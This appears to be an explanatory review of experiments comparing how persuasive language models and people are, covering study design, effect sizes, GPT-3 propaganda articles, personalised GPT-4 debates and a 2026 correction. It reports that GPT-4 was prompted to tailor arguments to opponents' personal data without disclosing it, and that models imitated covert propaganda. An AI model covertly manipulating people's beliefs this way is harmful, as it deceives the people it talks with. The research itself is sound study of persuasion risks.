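# Academic experiments comparing the persuasiveness of language models and people

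## What is compared in these experiments, and how is persuasion measured?

Since late 2022, university researchers have run randomized experiments testing whether large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are as persuasive as people. Participants rate how much they agree with a statement, for example that the government should ban smoking in public places. They then read a message or hold a text conversation meant to change their view, and rate the statement again. The persuader is an AI for some participants and a person for others, and the researchers compare how much the two groups' ratings changed.

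In the simplest experiments, people read a short political text written by either a model or a person. In others, they debate GPT-4 or another person online, or talk with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they believe. Some studies test tailoring, also called microtargeting, in which the persuader adapts its argument to personal data about the persuadee (the participant whose view it tries to change). In other studies, models compete with people who earn bonuses for persuading, with champion debaters, or with professional fundraisers.

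### The standard design

In the experiments on attitudes in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), each persuadee first rated three items about a UK policy proposal on scales from 0 to 100, and the average was their starting attitude. Software then assigned persuadees at random, as they arrived, to an AI persuader, a human persuader or a control group. The persuasive conversations lasted two to ten exchanges, with a median length of 14 minutes, and the persuadees then rated the three items again.

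Researchers assign participants at random because people who choose to talk with a chatbot may also be easier for it to persuade. Random assignment makes large groups about equal in age, politics and stubbornness, so researchers can attribute a difference in the final ratings to the conversations. This works less well if people quit one group more often than another. Across the four experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues ran, between 3.5 and 5 percent of matched persuadees left without giving a final answer, and in two of the four the dropout rate was lower in the AI and control groups than among people talking with humans. The researchers therefore recalculated AI's advantage under pessimistic assumptions about the missing people, and AI was still more persuasive.

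Researchers use a control group to account for changes in opinion that have nothing to do with persuasion. People who answer the same question twice rarely give exactly the same answer, and talking with a chatbot may itself affect their opinions. The effect of talking with a chatbot was a concern in *DeliberationBench* (2026) because half of its twelve topics were about relations between people and chatbots, so its control participants also talked with a chatbot, but about travel. In experiments that test single messages, the control group reads an irrelevant text instead. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, used short pieces on subjects such as the history of skiing.

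In a hypothetical example, three groups start with average support of 50 for a policy, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Group | Average before | Average after | Change | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 50 | 51 | 1 | – |
| AI persuader | 50 | 59 | 9 | 8 |
| Human persuader | 50 | 55 | 5 | 4 |

The persuasive effect is a group's average after persuasion minus the control group's average. This is 59 − 51 = 8 points for AI and 55 − 51 = 4 points for people, so AI's advantage is 8 − 4 = 4 points. The control group's average does not affect this advantage, which also equals 59 − 55, but it does affect the ratio. AI was twice as persuasive as people when measured against the control group, but 1.8 times as persuasive when measured by the raw changes of 9 and 5 points.

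An effect of 8 points is an average. Everyone may have moved by 8 points, or one person in five may have moved by 40 while the rest did not change, so it does not mean that 8 percent of people changed sides.

Because the groups' average starting ratings differ, researchers usually fit a regression that predicts the final rating from the starting rating and the group. This estimates the difference in final ratings between groups for people who started with the same rating. Hackenburg and colleagues also adjusted for the policy issue, the number of conversations a persuadee had already held, and differences in skill between persuaders. Bai and colleagues chose a fine, 101-point scale because they expected small effects. Other studies use coarser scales and report odds ratios, and reviews that pool studies convert the results to standardized effect sizes.

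### Does AI persuade, does it persuade better than people, and does it change what they do?

News reports and abstracts often run these questions together, though each needs its own comparison.

Researchers need a control group to learn whether AI persuades at all, and a human comparator (human persuaders or human-written texts in the same experiment) to learn whether it persuades better than people. Without the human group, the 8 points in the example would not show whether AI did better than a person, who might have managed 4 points or 12 with the same issue, the same persuadees and the same 15 minutes. A human figure from another study is a poor substitute, because effects also depend on the issue, the scale and how far participants' views can still shift. (In their first experiment, Bai and colleagues left out anyone whose support was already above 95.) For this reason, Hölbling, Maier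 and Feuerriegel (2025) accepted only direct comparisons between AI and humans in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*. They screened 112 records and found 7 studies that met this rule and their other requirements.

An experiment can also lack a control group that receives no persuasion. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had participants debate either GPT-4 or another participant, and used the debates between two humans as the reference group. Because no group had an unrelated chat instead, the design can show which opponent shifted people's views more, but it can't cleanly measure how much either shifted them compared with no persuasion.

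Studies that measure only attitudes are weak evidence about behavior, including studies that compare AI with humans. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models urged UK adults to sign real petitions. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website, entered a name and email address and submitted the form. People who had talked with a persuasive AI were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than the control group in the first experiment, and 19.7 points more likely in the second. Across the first experiment's 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the effect on support for the petition had almost no correlation (0.05) with the effect on signing. With only 15 combinations, and 8 in the second experiment, a modest link could have been missed. The experiments had no human persuaders,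 so they don't show whether AI or people would have collected more signatures.

A few of these experiments measure behavior. In the last of the experiments with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues gave persuadees a £1 bonus, had an AI or a professional canvasser ask them to donate to Save the Children, and recorded how much of the pound each persuadee gave. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) recorded which of two answers a quiz taker chose while a persuader argued for one of them in a chat window. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, so following bad advice reduced their earnings. But a quiz answer is a belief about a fact, which people may give up more readily than a view on gun control.

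### Better than which people?

The phrase "better than humans" takes its meaning from the human side of the experiment. The main comparisons differ on nearly every point that could matter:

| Study | Human comparator | Reward for persuading | Format | Outcome | What persuadees knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Lay writers | $100 for the best message | Single message | Policy support, 0–100 | Nothing about authorship |
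| Salvi and colleagues | Lay debaters | None | Ten-minute debate | Agreement, 1–5 | Opponent's identity, but only afterwards |
| Liu and colleagues | Lay persuaders | Bonus for success | Chat during a quiz | Answer chosen | Partner might be a person or an AI |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, attitude experiments | Lay persuaders, debaters, canvassers | Cash prizes | Dialogue | Attitude, 0–100 | Nothing about the partner |

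Lay persuaders are people without special training, usually workers from a paid survey site such as Prolific, and they may not try very hard. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), the working paper that preceded the published debate study, reported a flat payment of £2.50 regardless of how the debate went. Liu and colleagues argue that unmotivated humans can make AI look more persuasive than it is, so they paid their persuaders for results.

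Expert persuaders, who have proven skill or professional experience, are a harder comparison for models than ordinary people are. Hackenburg and colleagues paid ordinary survey workers £12 an hour and canvassers £140. Their debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, chose the policy issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours on research. But the experts had to persuade strangers by typing. The platform also blocked copying and pasting for everyone, to keep AI-written text out of the human messages, and the researchers accept that this may have slowed people who wanted to paste in prepared answers.

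Format also matters, because a persuader can answer objections in a dialogue, while a single message is a fixed text that the persuadee reads once. Results are easiest to interpret when both sides use the same format, but in some experiments they don't. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared a video of 30 to 60 seconds, in which a human advocate argued for immigration, with a live AI chat that had a median of seven turns and 614 words from the chatbot. All four models had a larger effect than the video. That result is useful to a campaign choosing between the two, but the experiment changed the persuader, the medium and the length at once, so it cannot show how a person would have done in the same chat.

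### Attitude change and perceived persuasiveness

Some studies measure perceived persuasiveness instead of a change of view, by asking readers how convincing a message is or which of two messages is more convincing. In *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey of the field's methods, Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) class this as a proxy, since a reader can find a message well argued without changing their opinion. Hölbling and colleagues preferred measures closer to real change wherever a study offered them, but two of their twelve estimates use readers' ratings.

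Researchers disagree about how poor a proxy ratings of persuasiveness are for changes in attitude. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* describes both sides. Several studies have found that people who rate a message as persuasive also tend to be the people it moves. Critics reply that this finding is about differences between readers, while the question is usually which message persuades more. Suppose readers give message A an average rating of 70 and shift their attitudes by 3 points, and give message B an average of 65 and shift by 5. Within each group, readers who gave higher ratings may well have shifted more, but the message with the higher average rating is still the less persuasive one. This objection applies fully to experiments that compare AI and human texts, because they compare messages. In support of ratings, Ma and colleagues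 found that anti-vaping ads that people rated as more persuasive left them less susceptible to vaping much later. Ratings are probably somewhat informative, but when a study has both measures, the change in attitude should count for more.

### Do participants know they are talking with an AI?

Researchers usually don't tell participants whether the persuader is a person or an AI, so that opinions about AI do not distort the measured effect of the arguments. Participants may still work it out. In the second experiment by Bai and colleagues, about 94 percent of the people who read AI-written messages thought a human had written them. In the live debates run by Salvi and colleagues, however, participants recognized GPT-4 about three times out of four when asked at the end.

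Whether people think a message comes from an AI or a human may affect its persuasiveness less than one would expect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), nearly 95 percent of the participants who saw a label naming an AI or a human author believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how much attitudes changed. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* presented the same kind of chatbot to some people as an AI tool and to others as a human expert, and also found no significant difference in the results. Ratings seem to be more sensitive to labels. Noels and colleagues describe work by Teigen and colleagues in which readers generally judged the same arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as AI-generated. One plausible reading is that labels affect how people rate a message more than how much it changes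 their attitudes.

### Confidence intervals, preregistration and independence

Researchers express the uncertainty in an estimate from a sample as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the experiment. If AI's advantage over people is 4 points with an interval from 2 to 6, chance is an unlikely explanation, but the same advantage with an interval from −1 to 9 is compatible with no advantage. The interval must be for the difference between AI and people, because AI can have an effect clearly above zero when people don't without this establishing that AI did better.

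In a preregistered study, the researchers publicly record the design and main analysis before they collect data, which makes it harder to try many analyses and report only the one that worked. Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered all four of their experiments with expert and lay persuaders but not the follow-up survey of September 2026, so its results call for a little more caution.

A result is independent when none of its authors works for the company that built the model, and developer-reported when it comes from that company. Hackenburg and colleagues' results are independent, since the team works at universities and at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and declared no competing interests. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports the developer's own tests of the model's articles and chatbots against articles by professional writers. Professional writers are a demanding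 comparison, and an outside team might well have chosen them too, but OpenAI was testing a model it sells.

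## Are political messages written by AI as persuasive as those written by people?

In most experiments with early language models, AI-written political messages changed readers' views about as much as messages written by ordinary people. The experiments used GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released between 2020 and 2022, and later GPT-4. All of these models are now several generations old. Some experiments measured readers' attitudes, while others measured only how persuasive readers found the messages.

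### GPT-3 against paid writers

Bai and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments with a total of 4,829 Americans in November and December 2022, and published the results in July 2025. The first two experiments compared AI with people. In the first, GPT-3 wrote 50 messages from a simple prompt asking for about 200 words that would persuade a reader to support a ban on smoking in public places. Fifty people recruited through Prolific wrote messages from the same instructions, with a $100 prize as an incentive. They all already leaned towards the ban, scoring 60 or more on the support scale. The second experiment repeated this with GPT-3.5 and a much more partisan issue, a ban on assault weapons.

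Participants were randomly assigned to four groups. The first read a random AI message from the 50, and the second read a random human message. The third read AI messages chosen by 300 participants, who had each looked at five of the AI's drafts and picked the one they thought most likely to persuade. The control group read an unrelated text. Everyone answered five questions about the policy before and after reading. Averaging the five answers gave a support score from 0 to 100, and the change in that score measured the change in attitude.

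The table gives each group's persuasive effect in points, with its 95% confidence interval.

| Message | Smoking ban (1,203 participants) | Assault weapons ban (2,016 participants) |
|---|---|---|
| AI, random draft | 3.62 (1.92 to 5.32) | 1.81 (0.69 to 2.93) |
| Human | 3.36 (1.67 to 5.05) | 2.35 (1.23 to 3.47) |
| AI, draft picked by a person | 5.04 (3.26 to 6.82) | 2.35 (1.23 to 3.46) |

All six effects are small, as is usual for political messages, but clearly above zero. A third experiment, which had no human-written messages for comparison, tested GPT-3.5 on a carbon tax, a child tax credit, paid parental leave and automatic voter registration. The average effect was 3.15 points.

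The drafts that people picked may have been more persuasive than random ones. Across both experiments, the difference was 0.94 points, with an interval from −0.01 to 1.88, which just includes zero. The picked drafts were also 0.56 points more persuasive than the human messages, with a wider interval from −0.94 to 2.06. A campaign can pick the best of five drafts in a few minutes, so even a one-point gain would take little effort. But Bai and colleagues cite research in which ordinary people were poor at predicting which political appeals work, which is a reason to doubt the gain.

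In an exploratory analysis of the first two experiments, the messages had less effect on strong Republicans than on strong Democrats, by about 5 points for the AI messages and about 4 points for the human ones. GPT-3 and the human writers therefore seem to have persuaded much the same people, and neither probably had much effect on strong Republicans, since the average effects were only 2 to 4 points.

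### How large a difference could these experiments have missed?

Bai and colleagues also compared the AI and human groups directly. The AI messages were 0.26 points more persuasive on the smoking ban (interval −1.60 to 2.12) and 0.52 points less persuasive on the assault weapons ban (interval −1.74 to 0.70). Neither difference is statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that the two kinds of message were similarly effective.

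It is fair to call these results similar but not equal, because an experiment too small to detect a real difference will also usually find no significant difference. On the smoking ban, the human messages moved people by 3.36 points, and the interval includes both an AI advantage of 2.12 points, which would make AI more than 60 percent more persuasive, and an AI deficit of 1.60 points, nearly half the human effect. On assault weapons, AI could have been 0.70 points better than people or 1.74 points worse, and the latter is about three quarters of the human effect of 2.35 points.

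To show that two things are equivalent, researchers choose the smallest difference that would matter and check whether the whole interval around the estimated difference lies within that margin. Both experiments would pass with a margin of 2.5 points, but neither would with a margin of 1 point. A 2.5-point margin is hard to defend because the effects of the human messages were 2.35 and 3.36 points.

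Combining the two experiments narrows the range. If the true difference between AI and people was the same in both, an average weighted by precision puts AI about 0.3 points behind, with an interval from roughly −1.3 to 0.7. A large AI advantage is therefore unlikely for these models, though a sizeable human advantage remains possible.

Besides finding no significant difference, Bai and colleagues report Bayes factors of about 25 and 23 in favor of no difference, meaning that the data were that many times more probable if AI and human messages had the same effect than under the alternative hypothesis. The size of a Bayes factor depends on the alternative, however. A hypothesis that allows for differences of 10 or 20 points fits these data badly, so a large factor against it is only weak evidence against a difference of 1 point.

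### GPT-3 against real propaganda

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-3's articles with propaganda from real campaigns, rather than with text by survey workers writing for a prize, who don't usually produce political messages. The researchers took six short English-language articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert operations, probably aligned with Iran or Russia. GPT-3 wrote three articles on each of the six topics. Its prompt contained one or two sentences with the original's main point, and three propaganda articles on unrelated subjects as examples of style and length. The researchers discarded drafts only if they were too short or too long.

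The survey took place in December 2021, with 8,221 US adults. The researchers had summed up each original article in one sentence, for example that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the wall on the US–Mexico border. Participants first rated their agreement with four of the six sentences without reading anything on the topic, which provided the control data. They then read an article on each of the other two topics and rated those sentences. These ratings measure belief rather than how persuasive participants found the articles. Because nobody rated the same sentence twice, the researchers had to infer any change in belief by comparing people who had read an article on the topic with people who had not.

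Without reading an article, 24.4 percent of participants agreed with the claims. Agreement rose to 47.4 percent after an original propaganda article and 43.5 percent after a GPT-3 article. These effects of 23 and 19 percentage points are much larger than the 2 to 4 points in the experiments on policy messages, but they aren't directly comparable, because Goldstein and colleagues counted the people who agreed, while Bai and colleagues averaged positions on a scale. The topics also differed. Few participants probably had firm views on who was paying for the wall, whereas most Americans have a firm view on gun control.

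Agreement was 3.9 percentage points lower after GPT-3's articles than after the propagandists', mainly because a few of GPT-3's articles did badly. Two of the 18 never made the intended claim. When a person removed them, agreement rose to 45.6 percent, and the remaining gap was no longer significant. Editing the prompts also raised agreement, to 46.4 percent. The researchers corrected typos and grammatical errors in the example articles and gave GPT-3 their own clear statement of the main point.

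Goldstein and colleagues report a still higher figure, 52.7 percent, for articles from edited prompts when they counted only the best of the three drafts on each topic. This would put AI with human help ahead of the original propaganda, but it probably overstates what a propagandist could achieve. The researchers used the same survey answers to pick the best drafts and to score them, whereas a propagandist would have to run a survey first or guess which draft was best. The highest of three uncertain averages is also usually high partly by luck, and the human side had only one article per topic.

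The test may also have favored GPT-3 because its prompt contained the main point that participants later rated, so its articles may have kept closer to that point than the originals did. To check, the researchers asked participants whether the articles were trustworthy and well written, and GPT-3's did at least as well as the originals. The researchers acknowledge that this is a low bar, since only 38.7 percent found the original propaganda trustworthy.

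AI may help propagandists more by letting them produce many articles than by making each one more persuasive. Goldstein and colleagues expected this. *Generative propaganda*, a 2025 study of a state-backed disinformation site, found that AI tools helped the site publish more articles on a wider range of subjects.

### Vaccination messages and health stories

*Working with AI to persuade* (Karinshak, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is one of two studies of health communication often cited alongside the political ones. It compared GPT-3's messages with ten messages about COVID-19 vaccination from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Each of 852 online workers read one message, with no author named, and rated it. GPT-3 appears to have outperformed professionals, as its messages scored higher for argument strength and effectiveness. These ratings measure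 perceived persuasiveness, and they supply the two ratings-based estimates in the meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues.

The participants also reported their attitude to vaccination after reading, which comes closer to measuring attitude change, though the researchers had not asked them beforehand. GPT-3's messages again did better than the CDC's, mostly among unvaccinated people, who averaged 0.50 after a GPT-3 message and −0.39 after a CDC message on a nine-point scale centered on zero. Vaccinated people were very favorable in both cases, averaging 3.61 and 3.46.

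The researchers selected the two sets of messages differently, however. GPT-3's training data ended in 2019, before the pandemic, and only 40 to 73 percent of its drafts were accurate, depending on the type of prompt. One described a made-up nasal spray, the "CAIV-19 vaccine", as approved against COVID-19. The researchers chose ten accurate, relevant drafts to represent the AI's best work. They chose the CDC posts to cover a range of topics, and some of these mainly gave information, such as when a person counts as fully vaccinated. So a careful editor working with GPT-3 could match or beat ordinary CDC posts, but GPT-3 could not have done so reliably on its own.

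*Can AI tell good stories?* (Chu and Liu, 2024) compared stories from earlier studies with versions that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, wrote from those studies' descriptions and materials. Three preregistered experiments measured how absorbed readers were, how much they mentally argued against the story, and whether their beliefs afterwards fitted its message. ChatGPT's stories were often as persuasive as the human ones. Readers argued less against the AI's version in two of the three experiments and found it less absorbing in one. Hölbling and colleagues used the study's results on policy support and intentions to act, so it belongs with the studies of attitudes rather than those of perceived persuasiveness.

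In the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI*, Chu says AI is good at writing consistently and logically but worse than people at writing engaging stories. If so, a story by GPT-4 may have persuaded readers by giving them little to object to, while a human story may have persuaded them by drawing them in.

### GPT-4 against political consultants

Bai and colleagues suggested that professionals might still write better messages than AI. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues tested this in late 2023 (*Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, 2025). Eight US political consultants wrote 18 messages of under 200 words, three for and three against each of these claims: US elections are rigged, deportations are a good solution to illegal immigration, and vaccine mandates are a good response to pandemics. GPT-4 wrote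 messages of the same average length. For some messages, the researchers told it to adopt the language and beliefs of a Democrat or a Republican.

The 4,955 participants, about half from each party, read one message on each issue and then answered four questions about their support for the claim. A control group answered without reading anything. The outcome is an attitude, but again it was not measured before the message.

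Having GPT-4 write as a partisan did little to make its messages more persuasive. Compared with ordinary GPT-4 messages, those written in the voice of the reader's own party were 1.23 points more persuasive when they argued for the claims and 1.28 points less persuasive when they argued against them. Neither difference was significant. Participants could tell which party GPT-4 was imitating only 46 percent of the time.

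GPT-4's ordinary messages were more persuasive than the consultants', by 3.01 points when arguing for the claims and 2.35 points when arguing against them. Both differences were significant, but the researchers had not preregistered this comparison. In the preregistered comparison, GPT-4 wrote in the voice of the reader's party. These messages were 4.24 points more persuasive than the consultants' when arguing for the claims, but not significantly more persuasive when arguing against them.

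However, all eight consultants were Democrats, and half of their messages argued for positions associated with the right. The next table shows the lead of ordinary GPT-4 messages over the consultants' messages, in points, for each side.

| Issue | Right-leaning position | Left-leaning position |
|---|---|---|
| US elections | Rigged: 4.14 | Not rigged: 0.86 |
| Deportations | A good solution: 3.39 | Not a good solution: −0.07 |
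| Vaccine mandates | Not a good response: 6.27 | A good response: 1.49 |

GPT-4's lead averages 4.6 points on the right-leaning positions and 0.8 points on the left-leaning ones, where no single difference is significant. The consultants did not write shorter messages for the right-leaning positions, so they may have tried just as hard. They may have been worse at arguing for positions they did not believe in, and Republican consultants might have argued for them better. Bai and colleagues had avoided this problem by accepting only writers who supported the policy.

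The fairest comparison is therefore on the left-leaning positions, where GPT-4 and the consultants were about equally persuasive. Matching the consultants is impressive for a model given a two-sentence prompt. But each position had only three messages per side, so one unusually strong or weak message could change the result a lot. The researchers add that consultants often work in groups and over weeks, and may be more used to writing slogans and speeches than messages of 8 to 12 sentences.

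### Can readers recognize AI texts, and do they mind?

Readers in these experiments could not tell AI texts from human ones. In the experiment on assault weapons, 94 percent of those who read an AI message thought a person had written it, as did about 95 percent of those who read a human message.

A year later, readers suspected AI more often but were no better at recognizing it. In the experiment with the consultants, 22 percent of people who read GPT-4's messages named an AI as the author, compared with 25 percent of those who read only human messages. ChatGPT had become famous in the meantime, which presumably led people to suspect AI behind any well-ordered text.

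On scales from 0 to 100, participants in the experiments by Bai and colleagues rated AI authors about 4 points better informed, 3 points more logical, 7 points less angry and 9 points less inclined to tell stories than human authors. They rated the two about equally warm, moral and creative. The differences in ratings reflect differences in the writing. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 almost never wrote "I", used longer words and scored much higher on a software measure of analytical language. Their messages were also longer, averaging 237 words against 200, which may partly explain why they seemed better informed.

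These impressions might explain how the messages persuaded readers. In a statistical analysis, Bai and colleagues linked the effect of AI messages to authors who seemed factual, logical and calm, and the effect of human messages to authors who seemed unique and original. They are rightly cautious about this explanation because the experiment did not vary the impressions themselves. Readers may well have seen an author as logical because the message had already persuaded them.

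Readers tend to like a text less when they are told that an AI wrote it. Palmer and Spirling (2024) had crowdsourced workers and a language model write arguments for and against positions in US politics, selected from the results, and asked other workers to judge which were stronger. Judges who did not know who wrote the arguments rated the AI's at least as highly as the human ones, but judges who knew preferred the human arguments. The study measured only perceived persuasiveness, so it does not show whether knowing who wrote the arguments would have made them less effective.

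The health studies disagree about whether an AI label makes a message less persuasive. In a second experiment with 1,496 people, Karinshak and colleagues labeled the same messages as the work of an AI, a doctor or the CDC, or gave no source. GPT-3's messages scored 3.93 out of 5 for argument strength without a label and 3.60 with an AI label, but attitudes to vaccination were similar whatever the label. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* reports a similar result. Chu and Liu, however, found that an AI label made their stories less absorbing, prompted more counterarguments and left readers with beliefs less in line with the story. One possible explanation is that the author matters more for a story than for an argument, since readers may care whether somebody lived through the events.

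### Newer models

Most of the evidence on single messages comes from old models. Hölbling and colleagues found no significant overall difference between AI and people, but the seven single-message estimates they included all came from GPT-4 or earlier models. Bai and colleagues expected their results to hold for later models, because the messages GPT-4 wrote from their smoking-ban prompt in November 2023 closely resembled GPT-3's in language. However, they did not test the new messages on readers, and messages with similar wording may not be equally persuasive.

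*LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) tested more recent models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4) on advertising. Participants saw an AI-generated ad and a human-made ad side by side and chose between them. The paper's subtitle describes the result as "persuasion superiority" for AI. One of the researchers, who had no training in advertising, picked the final AI version of each ad, so a person had again filtered the AI's output. The experiment measured which ad participants preferred and did not establish whether either ad changed anyone's mind.

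In 2026 experiments with live conversation, newer models were clearly more effective than people at changing attitudes. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were more persuasive than expert humans in text chats. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* reported that chatbots had a larger effect than a short campaign video. Both the models and the format had changed since the experiments of 2021 to 2023, so some of AI's gain may come from being able to answer the person it is persuading, and not from writing better arguments. Researchers could separate these two explanations by comparing how much a newer model's fixed text and a human text of the same length change attitudes.

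## Did GPT-4 out-argue people when it knew who they were?

In May 2025, Salvi and colleagues reported that GPT-4 was more persuasive than ordinary people in short online debates when it had a few facts about its opponent. The debates were live exchanges rather than fixed texts. They also reported that GPT-4 was more persuasive with these facts than without them, but they corrected this part of the analysis in September 2026. GPT-4's lead over people still stands, but it is now uncertain whether knowing about its opponents caused that lead.

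### How the debates worked

The researchers recruited 900 US adults through Prolific between December 2023 and April 2024. Participants first gave their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Every five minutes, software randomly assigned each participant who was ready an opponent, a topic and a side to defend. Before learning their side, they rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5. They then had four minutes to write an opening argument, three to rebut the opponent's opening and three to conclude. Afterwards they rated the proposition again and guessed whether they had debated a person or an AI.

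The 30 topics included whether the penny should stay in circulation, whether scientists should experiment on animals and whether students should wear uniforms. Each topic was the subject of 20 of the 600 debates.

The researchers ran 150 debates of each of four kinds, in which the opponent was either GPT-4 or another participant and either saw the participant's six answers or did not. When GPT-4 received the answers, the researchers prompted it to use them to choose more convincing arguments without mentioning any of them, and marked political orientation as important. The researchers threw out and repeated 20 debates in which someone had apparently used an AI tool or plagiarized, and 13 with unusable or incomplete answers.

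Half of the 600 debates were between two people and half were between a person and GPT-4, so 900 people took part. The main analysis uses 750 of them. In the human debates without personal data, neither side knew anything about the other, so the researchers counted both participants, 300 people in all. In the human debates with personal data, one person saw the other's answers. The researchers counted the 150 people whose answers were seen, since any tailoring was aimed at them, and left out the 150 who saw the answers. The two kinds of GPT-4 debate added 150 people each.

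### Results against human opponents

To measure persuasion, the researchers reversed some ratings so that a higher number always meant more agreement with the opponent. For example, if a participant had to defend school uniforms and rated the idea 4 out of 5, the rating became 2. They then estimated how each kind of opponent changed the odds of a higher final rating among people who had started with the same rating.

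| Opponent | Participants counted | Change in odds of greater agreement | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person without data | 300 | Reference | – |
| Person with data | 150 | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without data | 150 | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with data | 150 | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

Only the last result is statistically significant. GPT-4 without data may have been somewhat better than people, about equal, or slightly worse. People with data did no better than people without it, but they had to read the profile and work out how to use it within the same four minutes.

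The researchers also analysed the average change in rating, a simpler method that is easier to picture but less suited to a five-point scale. People who debated GPT-4 when it had data about them moved 0.36 points further towards their opponent than people who debated a person (interval 0.12 to 0.60). The scale is four points wide, so this equals 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100 (interval 3 to 15).

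### What do "81 percent" and "64 percent" mean?

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If 30 of every 100 people end up agreeing with a human opponent, the odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43. Raising them by 81.2 percent means multiplying by 1.812, which gives 0.78, or about 44 people in 100. GPT-4 would then persuade 14 more people in every 100 than the human opponent, an increase of 46 percent. If 60 people in 100 had agreed with the human, the same rise in odds would bring the number to 73, an increase of only 22 percent. "81 percent more effective" is therefore a misreading, because the same rise in odds can mean very different rises in the number of people persuaded.

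The figure in most headlines, 64.4 percent, is the odds of 1.812 to 1 converted to a probability (1.812 / 2.812). Salvi and colleagues describe it as how often GPT-4 with data was more persuasive than a human, when the two were not equally persuasive.

Excluding ties makes a large difference in the first example. If we compare a randomly chosen person who debated a human with one who debated GPT-4 with data, only GPT-4 wins agreement in about 31 of 100 such pairs, and only the human does in about 17. The other 52 are ties, in which both succeed or both fail. GPT-4 is ahead in 64 percent of the 48 pairs that are not ties, but in only 31 percent of all pairs. The conversion is exact for a yes-or-no outcome like this one. On the full five-point scale there would be fewer ties, and GPT-4's share of the remaining pairs would tend to be slightly lower than 64 percent.

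Two equally persuasive opponents would each be ahead in 50 percent of the pairs without ties, so GPT-4's result is about 14 percentage points better than even. This does not mean that GPT-4 was "64 percent more persuasive", which would require its persuasive effect to be 1.64 times the human one. The experiment had no control group, so it cannot measure that ratio. People who debated a person also moved slightly away from their opponent on average, so the human figure would not be a sensible base for a percentage.

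The publisher, Springer Nature, started the misreading with a press release, reproduced in Scimex's *Could ChatGPT be more persuasive than people?*, that described GPT-4 both as more persuasive than humans 64 percent of the time and as 64.4 percent more persuasive. Gizmodo repeated the second description in *AI Can Beat You in a Debate*. Timm, Talele and Haimes (2025) made a similar mistake with the odds in *Tailored Truths*, describing models in this experiment as about 80 percent more persuasive when they had the opponent's demographic data. Dolan (2025), in *Scientists demonstrate that "AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality"*, mentions that the figure leaves out ties but also quotes Salvi calling the result "a landslide".

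### The correction of September 2026

The original paper also compared the two versions of GPT-4 and concluded that GPT-4 with personal data strongly outperformed GPT-4 without it. The P-value for the difference was 0.04, just below the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The 2024 working paper by Salvi and colleagues had reported the same P-value.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) corrected that P-value on September 3, 2026, in *Author Correction*, attributing the mistake to a calculation error. In the corrected analysis, personal data raised the odds of greater agreement by 48.7 percent, with an interval from −2.9 to +127.6 percent and a P-value of 0.07. The 48.7 percent estimate fits the figures already in print, since 1.812 / 1.219 is about 1.487. The mistake concerned how confident the researchers could be that the difference was not due to chance.

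The debate experiment does not show that personal data made GPT-4 more persuasive. In the table, GPT-4 beat people significantly with the data and not without it, but the difference between GPT-4's two results was not significant. For example, one chatbot might be 5 points more persuasive than people, with an interval from 1 to 9, and another 3 points more persuasive, with an interval from −1 to 7. Only the first result is significant, yet the chatbots differ by just 2 points. If the estimates are independent, the interval for that difference runs from about −4 to 8, so the second chatbot could easily be the more persuasive one.

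The correction therefore removes the claim that the experiment showed tailoring made GPT-4 more persuasive. The researchers now advise caution about attributing GPT-4's advantage to personalization alone rather than to its general persuasive ability. The experiment still shows that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than paid survey workers without it.

The corrected paper also keeps the statement that GPT-4 used personal information more effectively than humans did. This is harder to support because it requires comparing the effect of having the data for GPT-4 (+48.7 percent) with the effect for people (−15.7 percent). A rough calculation from the published intervals puts GPT-4's multiplier about 76 percent above the human one, with an interval from around zero to more than 200 percent, so the difference is borderline significant. GPT-4 with data was clearly more persuasive than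 people with data, but it may have been the better debater for reasons unrelated to the data.

The experiment was too small to settle whether tailoring helps. An increase of 48.7 percent in the odds would be substantial, and the interval extends to more than double that. If the true benefit were as large as the estimate, each version of GPT-4 would have needed roughly 350 debates, rather than 150, for an 80 percent chance of a significant result. Other experiments have tested tailoring on far more people.

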